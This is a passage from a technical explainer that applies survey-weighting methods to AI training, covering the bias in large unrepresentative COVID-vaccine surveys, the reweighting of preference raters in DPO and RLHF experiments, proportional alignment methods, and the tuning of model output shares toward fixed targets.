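Pew Research Center also compared raking with two other methods. Matching finds the most similar opt-in respondent for each person in a representative target sample, here of 1,500 people, and discards the other respondents. Propensity weighting uses a model to estimate how likely someone with given characteristics is to be in the opt-in sample, and gives more weight to the kinds of people who are unlikely to be there. Pew reports the following average errors, in percentage points, compared with 8.4 without weights.

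| Method | Demographics, 2,000 interviews | Demographics, 8,000 interviews | With political variables, 2,000 | With political variables, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Matching | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The best adjustment left an average error of 6.0 points, removing only about 30% of the bias. Adding the political variables to the demographic ones lowered the average error by a further 1.4 points, whereas no method or combination of methods beat raking by more than 0.3 points. With raking, quadrupling the sample left the estimates just as biased and only shrank their margin of error, from 1.8 points to 0.5.

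The gains depended on the subject. On political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points without weighting, 19.4 with demographic weights and 10.6 with the political variables. The share of registered voters in the raw samples was 19 points too high, so correcting it also lowered the share who said they had voted. But the share who reported voting in 2014 was still 17 points too high. Some of that error may come from people who said they had voted when they hadn't.

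Weighting made the estimates of personal finances worse. The samples had too many people with postgraduate degrees and too many with low incomes. Reducing the weight of highly educated people corrected the education imbalance but worsened the income imbalance, because people with more education tend to have higher incomes.

### Very large samples with the wrong answer

In early 2021, two large surveys tracked how many US adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The survey by the Delphi research group and Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, found that by May the Delphi-Facebook estimate was 17 percentage points too high and the Household Pulse estimate 14 points too high. An online panel run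 by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses, stayed close to the official figures. Household Pulse matched the population on education and race after weighting, so matching those margins was not enough to remove the bias.

An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 explains how this can happen. If n people answer out of a population of N, the error of the unweighted average is exactly

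correlation between answering and the outcome × √((N − n)/n) × standard deviation of the outcome

Suppose 60% of 255 million adults are vaccinated and 250,000 of them answer the survey. The second factor is 32 and the third is 0.49, so a correlation of 0.011 produces an error of 17 points. In a random sample, the correlation would typically be around 0.00006. A random sample of eight people typically has the same 17-point error, since 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.17² is about 8. Bradley and colleagues likewise put the effective sample size of the largest survey below 10. Kish's formula cannot measure this loss because it covers only unequal weights.

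The same pattern appeared in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) compared two surveys with official records from May to September 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overestimated vaccine uptake by 37 percentage points on average even after weighting, and the smaller, with a median of 2,700, by 14 points.

*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. It found that 29 differed significantly from the official rate, and 24 of those overestimated it. The median error was 9.8 percentage points. These errors may reflect false reports of vaccination as well as selection. Seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated the rate, so a correction based on them would have made most of the later errors worse.

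### Predictions for models

When a developer reweights two groups of raters or personas, the effect on any average is

change in the average = change in one group's share × difference between the groups

In the earlier example of offensive tweets, the two groups of raters differed by 40 points, and weighting moved the result by 6.7 points. If they had differed by 4 points, the same weights would have moved it by 0.7 points. Matching a model to demographic targets should therefore change its behavior little unless those demographics explain the behavior. Similarly, when Pew added political variables to its weights, estimated support for the Affordable Care Act fell from 51% to 46%, but the share who thought the economic system unfairly favors powerful interests stayed at 72%.

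Song and Hong pointed out that matching personas exactly to the census is not enough if the simulated people answer differently from the real ones. Generating more personas would then only narrow the margin of error around a wrong figure. Auditors can check the personas' answers against real survey answers.

A combination of output features that has no target of its own should keep the original model's pattern, like the link between yes answers and mentions of cost in the earlier example. Suppose half of a model's biographies are about women and half are about doctors, but 37.5% are about male doctors and 12.5% about female doctors, so three quarters of the doctors are men. If the targets are 50% women and 50% doctors, the model already meets them, and the exact tilt changes nothing. Adding a third target of 25% female doctors would make half of the doctors women.

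## Experiments that reweight the people whose preferences train the model

Weighting raters is the most direct way to apply survey methods to a language model, because the raters are people whom a developer can compare with census figures. But the developer puts the weights into a training objective instead of computing an average as a pollster would, and the model's behavior may not follow the weighted average.

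### Where a rater's weight enters

In preference training, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual model of these choices, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each response a reward r and assumes

P(rater prefers response 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m)), where m = r(1) − r(2)

Training looks for rewards that make the raters' actual choices likely. The loss for one comparison is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is now the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If L(i) is the average loss over rater i's comparisons and w(i) is that rater's weight, the weighted objective is

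[sum over raters of w(i) × L(i)] ÷ [sum of w(i)]

Averaging within each rater first stops people who made many comparisons from counting more than others.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, as before, the best model is p(x) = base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z, so r(x) equals β × log(p(x)/base(x)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO puts this expression for the reward into the loss and trains the model on the comparisons, so the weights enter the loss in the same place as they do for a reward model.

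When many raters compare the same two responses, weights do the same job as in a poll. The loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the weighted share s who prefer the first response, so m = log(s/(1 − s)). If raking raised that share from 48% to 61%, as in the trimming example, m would rise from −0.08 to 0.45.

### Copying the labels of underrepresented raters

Eckman and colleagues ran the simplest test of weighted raters, using a method called PAIR to copy labels from type B, one of two simulated types of labeler. They started with 3,000 tweets and used 12 real labels for each. To simulate the two types, they lowered the real labelers' rate of "offensive" answers by 5 to 30 percentage points for type A and raised it by the same amount for type B.

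Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on four sets of tweets that differed in the labels attached to each tweet. The balanced set had six type A labels and six type B labels per tweet. One skewed set had six type A and three type B, and the other had nine type A and three type B. The repaired set duplicated the three type B labels in the first skewed set, which gave it 12 labels per tweet but an effective sample size of only eight by Kish's formula. For each trained model, they measured the average gap between the predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the original labelers who called it offensive.

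By survey arithmetic, the average skewed label should be too low by a third of the bias, because the two types differ by twice the bias and type B's share is one third instead of one half (1/6 × 2 = 1/3). At a bias of 30 points, that would be 10 points, or 15 in the set with nine and three. Consistent with this, the models' gap grew with the bias when they learned from either skewed set, while the gap after repair stayed close to that of the balanced set throughout.

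The repair made little difference to F1, a standard accuracy score that combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags. F1 depends only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls, so lowering a predicted probability from 80% to 70% leaves the label unchanged. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the problem and the repair.

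Copying labels did not help with hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels. For biases of 10 to 20 points, the balanced set had the largest gap. Eckman and colleagues suspect that the rarity of the label and the design of their simulation explain these results. Suppose 5% of the original labelers called a tweet hate speech and the bias is 20 points. Type A's rate can fall only to zero, while type B's rises to 25%, so a balanced pool averages 12.5%. A pool with two thirds type A averages 8.3%, which is closer to the original 5%. The skewed pool can therefore look better for reasons unrelated to representation. On tweets where 40% to 60% of labelers saw hate speech, the limit at zero has no effect, and the balanced and repaired sets did better than the skewed ones.

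### A citizens' panel of raters

PAIR's raters were simulated, and the simulation was designed so that their types explained the bias. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, a 2026 study, used real people. Sortition is the random selection of citizens for an assembly, and RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raters came from PRISM, a public dataset that records people's demographics and their preferences between model responses.

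In the study's preprint, the researchers set quotas on seven characteristics to match US adults. A panel could include any number of people from ambiguous categories, which amounts to giving a target a penalty of zero in penalized calibration. The LEXIMIN algorithm then built a lottery over panels of 145 raters that met the quotas, making the smallest of any candidate's chances of selection as large as possible. The panel they drew was within 4.4 percentage points of every constrained target.

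The Hard Panel model learned only from those 145 people. The Soft Panel model learned from every rater, weighted by the rater's chance of selection, π(i). These probabilities can serve as weights because the lottery's selection would make the raters representative. A pollster would instead divide by the chance of selection, to undo a selection that has already happened.

The two schemes have the same objective on average. For a panel of k raters, the Hard Panel loss is the sum of L(i) over its members, divided by k. Rater i is a member with probability π(i), so the average over the lottery is

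[sum over all raters of π(i) × L(i)] ÷ k

Every panel has k members, so the raters' selection probabilities add up to k, and the average Hard Panel loss equals the Soft Panel loss. But the models can still differ. If one-member panels were drawn from two raters who disagreed, each possible Hard Panel model would learn one rater's opinion, while the Soft Panel model would learn that opinion is split.

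The researchers compared both schemes with three other versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the untuned base model, a model trained on all raters without weights, and one trained on a subset that PRISM flags as representative of the US. They judged the models against a constitution, a list of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers five times per question. The score below gives four points for first place and none for last. The number of passes over the data follows from the study's fixed number of training steps.

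| Model | Raters | Comparisons | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The order was the same for Llama models with one and three billion parameters. In direct comparisons at eight billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the unweighted one 62% of the time, and the Soft Panel model beat it 52% of the time.

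### Why the small panel did better

Better demographic balance cannot explain why the Hard Panel scored 2.46 and the Soft Panel 2.01. The Soft Panel's weighted make-up equals the average make-up of the panels in the lottery, so it meets the same quotas. Weighting raised the score by much less, from 1.93 to 2.01.

Repetition is one possible explanation. All the tuned models trained for 3,538 steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each comparison about 20 times and the Soft Panel model only twice. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that DPO models can keep winning more comparisons after their loss on held-out data has begun to rise, so repetition does not necessarily do harm.

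The researchers checked a related explanation, that training on small datasets changed the parameters more. They cut training to 2,200 steps for the Hard Panel and 2,100 for the US subset, so that the parameters changed by about the same amount in each model. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only a little. But the Hard Panel model still made about 12 passes over its data. It scored 2.44 at that point, compared with 2.12 for the US subset after about as many passes in the main experiment. Repetition therefore explains little of the gap between the two small groups, though it may explain why both beat the two large ones.

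The result may also be partly due to luck. The researchers drew only one panel from the lottery, and they computed their confidence intervals by resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so the intervals don't measure how much the result would vary with a different panel. Training on several panels, and on random groups of 145 raters chosen without quotas, would help to separate the effects of luck, repetition and representation.

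The raters' nationalities make a demographic explanation even harder to accept. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The researchers included raters outside the United States to enlarge the pool, so a British rater could fill a quota for Americans of the same age and sex. Survey weighting would justify this substitution only if British and American people of the same age and sex had similar preferences on average. The Hard Panel nevertheless beat the US subset on principles that Americans wrote.

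The evaluation shows which answers GPT-5.2 rates closest to the principles, so a high score doesn't mean that the model being evaluated gives each opinion as often as the public does.

The preprint concluded that enforcing representativeness when collecting preferences works better than correcting for a lack of it afterward. The researchers were more cautious in the later version for ICML, a machine learning conference. After trying other panel sizes, other weighting functions and a second preference dataset, they called the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel remained best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive where cutting the data down to one panel lost much higher-quality comparisons.

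### Why weights can fade in large networks

The Soft Panel might also have trailed because weights can lose their effect as a large network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier on 5,000 photos of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, networks trained with very different weights classified similar shares of the images as dogs.

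The loss function explains much of this. When m is large, log(1 + exp(−m)) is close to exp(−m), so a weight w turns the loss into

w × exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing m by 5.5. If the network can classify every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss by making every m larger. Log w stays fixed as m grows, so the weight matters less and less. In the limit, for the simple linear networks that theorists have analyzed, the boundary between the classes depends only on where the examples lie. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally describe how this happens during training in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

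When a network fits all its training examples, it makes no compromise between them for the example weights to change. Pollsters don't have this problem, because a single average can't match every respondent.

Removing examples had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. When they trained on fewer photos of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence by keeping m from growing indefinitely, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced this pattern, including the difference between L2 regularization and dropout.

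The Hard Panel removes raters and the Soft Panel weights them, but the Soft Panel's weights may not have lost their effect during training as the weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments did. The Soft Panel model made only two passes over its data. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, the shares took more than 100 passes to settle under extreme weights. Developers usually train BERT for three or four passes on such a task. The Soft Panel's lead over the unweighted model also grew with model size, from 0.04 points at one billion parameters to 0.08 at eight billion. The lead should have shrunk if larger models fitted the data faster and the weights then stopped affecting them.

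Whether weights fade in preference training probably depends on how many people judge each pair. PAIR's models had 12 labels per tweet, many of them contradictory. No model can perfectly fit both a yes and a no for the same tweet, so the shares keep their influence no matter how long training lasts. In PRISM, people judged responses within their own conversations, so a large model could fit almost every comparison without trading off one rater's judgments against another's.

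Longer training would make that more likely. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that models trained for too long on reasoning problems memorize their data. Of the three models, which ranged from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the largest memorized the most. Stopping early would preserve the effect of the rater weights, but in the DPO experiments on over-optimization, stopping at the lowest held-out loss gave a worse model. No published experiment appears to have tracked the effect of rater weights over many passes of preference training, so the evidence for language models is mostly indirect.

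### How much the choice of raters matters

The differences between groups of raters limit how much reweighting can change a model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on one group's ratings at a time to find out how large these differences are. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who rated responses to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants did.

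The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with one to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on ratings from stricter groups were stricter themselves. Those trained on women's ratings gave less toxic responses than those trained on men's. Responses were also more emotionally aware after training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and from white raters rather than Black raters. These differences were between 0.035 and 0.049 on scores assigned by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

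Technical choices mattered more. The table below compares effects on the toxicity score. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

| Choice | Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Women or men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 |
| Disagreement | All ratings kept or majority vote | 0.084 |
| Training method, with two goals at once | DPO or GRPO | 0.139 |

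The first row compares a pool of only women with a pool of only men. A real correction would be far smaller. If weights raised women's share of the pool from 40% to 50% and the effect were proportional, the score would change by 0.0035. Gender also explains only part of the disagreement. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, and agreement was low even within each demographic group.

Most of the majority vote's disadvantage seems to come from discarding the minority's view rather than from leaving fewer ratings to train on. Averaging the ratings also leaves one per response, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as the 0.242 from keeping them all. The majority vote reduced it by only 0.158.

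How preferences are combined can matter as much as whose they are. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports experiments with simulated PRISM raters in which both a jury's make-up and its voting rule could substantially change the outcome, especially when the jurors' preferences differed.

### Proportional raters, lopsided outputs

Even perfect weights don't make a model's outputs proportional. Suppose the weighted share s who prefer response 1 is exactly right, the base model gives both responses equally often, and training reaches its optimum. The reward difference is log(s/(1 − s)), and the exponential tilt divides it by β, so the tuned model's odds of giving response 1 are

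(s ÷ (1 − s)) to the power 1/β

When β is 1, the odds are s/(1 − s), so the outputs match the raters. The sortition study used a β of 0.1, which raises those odds to the tenth power.

| Weighted share of raters | Share of outputs, β = 1 | Share of outputs, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 48% | 31% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 61% | 61% | 99% |

Weighting raises the raters' share from 48% to 61% and the share in the model's outputs from 31% to 99%. The outputs now favor the correct majority, but they are less proportional than before. Setting β to 1 doesn't fix this in general, because tuning still multiplies the base model's odds by the raters' odds. If the base model gives response 1 95% of the time and 70% of raters prefer it, the tuned model gives it 98% of the time.

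Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a model that always gives the response the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* to show that a tiny change in opinion, from just under half to just over, can reverse all of a model's outputs. They show the same for Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a model whose responses no other model's would beat in a majority of comparisons.

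In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the single reward function with a collection of them, each of which produces its own model. For any two responses, the share of functions that score the first higher should match the share of raters who prefer it.

### Recovering population shares from comparisons

Kim and colleagues instead change how one model turns comparisons into probabilities. Their target is the share of people who rank each response first, which can't always be determined from comparisons alone. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. The same is true if all six possible rankings are equally common. But nobody in the first population ranks B first, while a third of the second population does.

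Comparisons do set an upper limit. Anyone whose first choice is A prefers A to every other response, so the share of such people can't exceed A's support in its worst comparison. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and give each response a probability proportional to it:

P(response i) = u(i) ÷ (sum of all the u's)

For example, suppose 45% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A. B beats A by 55% to 45% and C by 80% to 20%, so B's limit is 55%.

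| Response | First choice of | Limit u | Kim and colleagues' method | Standard training without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 37.5% | 0% |
| B | 35% | 55% | 45.8% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 16.7% | 0% |

Standard training favors B because it ranks well with everyone, although more people rank A first. Kim and colleagues' method still gives B too much, but A and C each get 83% of their true share. That figure is one divided by 1.2, the sum of the limits, and every response gets at least that fraction of its true share. A developer can therefore calculate this guaranteed minimum from the comparisons without knowing which group each rater belongs to.

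Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies four axioms, or formal requirements:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in people's rankings never makes the model give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the model favors the first.
- Population-proportional alignment: each response gets at least some positive fraction α of its first-choice share.
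- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that lies about its preferences can gain only a limited amount. Under this method, its favorite response can get at most halfway from the group's share to 100%, so a group of 20% can never push it above 60%.

No method can satisfy the third axiom and also always choose a response that a majority prefers to each alternative. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the outputs from proportional to the majority's choice.

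One experiment compared standard training with the proportional method, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. Standard training had a win rate of 78%, meaning people preferred its recommendations to a random movie 78% of the time, but its α was zero because some people's favorites were never recommended. The proportional method raised α to 0.49 but lowered the win rate to 60%.

The results were weaker for the three-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On questions about favorite colors, α was 0.09, compared with zero for DPO, so at least one color still got less than a tenth of its share. On two tests with ordinary prompts, α rose from 0.13 to 0.14 for the level of expertise in the responses and from 0.38 to 0.50 for their style. GPT-4.1 had to sort those responses into groups, which added noise.

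Rater weights and the proportional method correct different errors. Weights can make the share of comparisons favoring each response represent the population. The proportional method then keeps the model from always producing the response that a small majority prefers. If the sample of raters is skewed and unweighted, the method will reproduce that skew proportionally in the model's outputs.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

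A model with information about its users can give different groups different mixes of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this to give each group a guarantee about its welfare, the average value its members get from the responses. For example, if half of users value only response A and the other half value only response B, any fixed mix of the two has an average value of one half, while giving each half its preferred response has an average value of one.

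Real groups overlap, since one person may be both young and a graduate. Training separately on every combination would split the data into as many as 2^K parts for K groups, much as post-stratification on many characteristics leaves most cells nearly empty. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one mix of responses per group. When a user arrives, it combines the mixes for that user's groups, collects one comparison, and updates those mixes. With enough users, no fixed mix can beat the resulting policy by much in comparisons within any group.

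The remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√(T × p), where T is the number of users and p is the group's share of them. A group that makes up 1% of users therefore has about ten times the error of the whole population, just as a small subgroup in a poll has a wide margin of error.

Brodkey and colleagues measure the loss of welfare by distortion, which is the welfare that a group would get from its best fixed mix divided by what it actually gets. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee allows a distortion of up to

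(c/2) × (exp(c) + 1) ÷ (exp(c) − 1)

where c measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. The limit is 1.08 when c is 1 and 2.53 when c is 5. More consistent choices make it worse because they hide how strongly people feel. Someone who always picks the slightly better response looks the same as someone who cares a great deal.

In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The guarantee concerns what each group gets, so it sets no target for the outputs as a whole. If 70% of users want a yes, 30% want a no, and their groups reveal which, a model could give each user only the answer their group prefers and still produce the population's 70/30 split. A model that drew its answers at random with those probabilities would give a no to 30% of the users who want a yes.

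## Experiments that tune outputs to fixed shares

Reweighting raters changes a model's output shares only indirectly. A developer can instead set target shares and train the model to match them. In theory, an exponential tilt solves this problem exactly. Experiments on language and image models show how close training comes to that solution.

### Estimating a tilt and training towards it

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues tried tuning the outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to fixed shares. They first trained it on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it then wrote were about women.

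They worked in two stages. First they estimated α from a large sample of the model's texts, as a pollster would. Then they trained the model on texts weighted by

weight of x = base(x) × exp(α · h(x)) ÷ sampler(x)

where sampler(x) is the probability of the text under the model that generated it. Each training step makes a text more probable in proportion to its weight. At the start, the original model generates the texts, so these are ordinary survey weights. Once the model in training is closer to the tilt than the current sampler, it takes over as the sampler. Its texts need less correction, so the weights become more even. A developer who raises a rare feature in stages gains in the same way. When Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use words of three levels of rarity, updating the sampler sped up training most for the rarest words.

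The table shows their results for biographies. They tuned the share of women on its own and the shares of the four professions together. The last two columns are calculated from their figures, and the design effect uses the formula for raising or lowering a single feature.

| Feature | Before | Target | After | Part of the gap closed | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% | 78% | 1.00 |
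| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% | 80% | 1.06 |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% | 71% | 1.87 |
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% | 69% | 3.65 |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% | 48% | 11.03 |

Survey weighting predicts that the rarer a feature is, the harder it will be to raise to a substantial share, and the results follow that order almost exactly. The order also held when the targets were 100% for one profession and 50% for women. Sports rose from 17.5% of biographies to 92.9%, art from 11.4% to 88.6%, business from 10.1% to 82.4%, and science from 1.2% to 74.7%.

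But in survey weighting, weights that satisfy the equations meet every target exactly, and the noise affects only the other estimates. Survey weighting therefore gives no reason to expect missed targets. At least three things could explain why GPT-2 fell short of its targets.

The search for α stopped when the squared misses added up to less than 0.01. A single target could be off by up to 10 percentage points, so the tilt for women may have been set to reach only 40%. This tolerance is too small to explain the 20-point miss on science.

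Another is that the targets for the four professions add up to 100%. If no biography counts towards more than one of them, this leaves no room for biographies outside the four, which made up 57% of the original set. Only an infinite α could remove these completely. After tuning, the four professions added up to 74%.

Training itself can also fall short of the target share. Khalifa and colleagues sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. When the model was best at predicting texts it hadn't seen, only 56% of its own outputs contained the word, even though every training text did. The share rose with more training, but by then the model was overfitting. A pollster who kept the same 4,600 texts would have a share of exactly 100%. The training texts all had equal weight, so uneven weights can't explain the miss,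 although filtering had already cut the million outputs to 4,600.

### Penalizing the miss or estimating a reward

Smith and colleagues proposed two training objectives, both of which need only a way to generate outputs, compute their probabilities and measure their features.

The penalty method minimizes

sum over targets of (model's share − target)² + λ × KL(p || base)

Dividing this by λ gives penalized calibration, with KL divergence as the distance and the same penalty weight, 1/λ, on every target. At each step, the model generates a batch of outputs, and a program measures their features and compares the shares with the targets. Some of the miss is due to chance. For example, if the target is 50% yes and the model outputs yes with probability 0.5, the squared miss in batches of 100 still averages 0.0025. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise from the squared miss,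 add the KL term, and update the parameters to raise the probability of outputs that lower the total.

They also show that the penalty acts like a reward that depends on the remaining miss:

α = (2/λ) × (target − model's share)

Training settles short of the target because, if the miss were zero, there would be no reward and the KL term would pull the model back towards its starting point. For the model that starts at 95% yes with a target of 70%, the best solution is 78% when λ is 0.1 and 71% when λ is 0.01. Since every target has the same λ, the target that needs the strongest tilt has the largest miss.

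The reward method avoids this by estimating α in advance from a sample of the original model's outputs. It then tunes the model with the fixed reward α · h(x) and a KL penalty. There is no λ to choose, but any error in α remains in the reward throughout training.

Khalifa and colleagues aim for the same tilt but minimize KL(tilt || model), whereas the reward method minimizes KL(model || tilt). The first divergence is an average over the tilted distribution, so rare outputs get large weights. The second is an average over the model's own outputs, which all count equally. Equal weighting prevents a few outputs with large weights from dominating a training step, but the model still learns about a rare feature only from batches that contain it.

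Smith and colleagues compared the methods by asking Gemma-2-9B-IT, Google's open nine-billion-parameter language model, for short children's stories about people in various professions. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer. Telling the model to use male and female characters with roughly equal probability reduced the imbalance across professions but did not remove it. They then set a target of equal numbers of male and female characters in each of eight professions, with a separate α for each profession. The method of Khalifa and colleagues cut the imbalance by about 81%, and the reward method cut it by slightly more. The penalty method cut it by up to 94% but moved the model further from the original.

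According to Smith and colleagues, Khalafi and colleagues developed a related method in 2026 for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. The method alternates between training the model and updating α. Khalafi and colleagues tested it on at most four targets at once. Smith and colleagues tested a more general version, which adds a multiple of the remaining miss to α at regular intervals. α keeps changing until the miss is gone, so this version can sustain the tilt without a leftover miss. If the targets were infeasible, α would grow without bound, like the factors in a raking procedure that never converges. In simulations, this version did about as well as the penalty method but had one more setting to tune.

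Other methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust the shares at inference time, while the model is generating outputs. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) is an example for diffusion models. These methods avoid the compute needed for training, but Smith and colleagues point out that sampling from a fine-tuned model takes no more compute than sampling from the original.

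### Rare outputs in simulations

Smith and colleagues looked for where their methods fail by simulating a small diffusion model whose outputs are numbers in two separate clusters, or modes. They made one mode progressively rarer and trained the model to halve that mode's share, using batches of 100 outputs. Both methods removed about 80% to 90% of the error when the mode started at 1% of outputs, and about half when it started at 0.1%.

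In another simulation, the target was for the rare mode to make up 80% of the outputs. Both methods came close to this target from starting shares as low as 0.1%.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from the design effect, which is 640 for raising a feature from 0.1% to 80% and almost exactly 1 for halving it. The mismatch arises partly because the halving experiment measured error relative to the target. The original miss on a 0.1% mode was only 0.05 percentage points, so even a tiny absolute error was large in relative terms.

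The rest probably comes from drawing new outputs during training. With a starting share of 0.1%, about 90% of batches contain no output from the rare mode. Training to raise the share gives the model more examples of the mode to learn from as it succeeds, while training to halve the share gives it fewer. The design effect describes a fixed sample, so it doesn't account for this difference.

Below 0.1%, the penalty method nearly reached the ideal solution in runs that happened to draw enough outputs from the rare mode, and left the model unchanged in the others. The reward method left the model unchanged in every run.

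### Many targets at once

Smith and colleagues also varied the number of targets. Each output had k independent features, each of which started at 50% and had a target of 80%. They estimated α for the reward method from 100,000 outputs. This worked well with fewer than 10 targets, but with more than 30, the targets were very likely to be infeasible for the sample.

The design effect predicts this failure quite well. Raising one feature from 50% to 80% has a design effect of 1.36. With independent features, the design effects multiply:

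| Targets | Design effect | What 100,000 outputs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 73,529 |
| 10 | 22 | about 4,600 |
| 30 | 10,143 | about 10 |

Each target is modest on its own, but with 30 of them the sample is worth only about ten equally weighted outputs.

The targets become infeasible because the sample contains no outputs with enough of the features. Suppose 100 features each have a target, and meeting every target requires outputs to have 80 of the features on average. The original model produces an output with at least 80 features less than once in a billion times. If every output in the sample has fewer than 80, no weighted average can reach 80. The model itself can still meet the targets because it gives outputs with at least 80 features a positive probability.

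The penalty method doesn't need an α estimated from a fixed sample, and it removed most of the miss even with 1,000 targets. In doing so, it moved the model further from the original than necessary, and this excess KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of targets. The penalty method still did better when Smith and colleagues gave the reward method the exact α, so a bad estimate of α is not the reward method's only weakness.

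The same problem appeared with two models that design proteins. Both produced too few proteins with beta strands, one of the basic structures that protein chains fold into. To match natural proteins, Smith and colleagues set 99 targets, each for the share of proteins with no more than given amounts of helices and beta strands. The penalty method could use all 99, but for the reward method they had to cut the number to 15 to make the targets feasible, much as the statisticians of the US drug use survey merged categories when their targets conflicted.

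The penalty method reduced the distance from natural proteins almost fivefold for Genie2, a diffusion model, and twofold for ESM3-open, a model that fills in masked parts of a protein. The reward method reduced it twofold for Genie2 and 1.6-fold for ESM3-open. However, the tuned models also produced more designs that probably couldn't exist as real proteins. These made up 14% of Genie2's designs after tuning with the penalty method. Adding more randomness to Genie2's sampling also increased variety, but then 74% of the designs failed.

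### Features and prompts without a target

Exact reweighting changes an untargeted feature only through its association with the targeted ones. Training can change it in other ways, as it did when Smith and colleagues tuned TarFlow, an image model, to produce equal shares of six wild animals. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101. The table gives the shares they report for their best tuned model, against a target of 16.7% for each animal.

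| Animal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 35.9% | 22.5% |
| Leopard | 27.0% | 16.7% |
| Cheetah | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| Tiger | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| Wolf | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Fox | 2.6% | 15.7% |
| None of these | Almost none | 8.3% |

The shares of the two rarest animals came close to their targets, while the share of tigers moved away from its target, so rarity explains the misses less well here than it does for the biographies.

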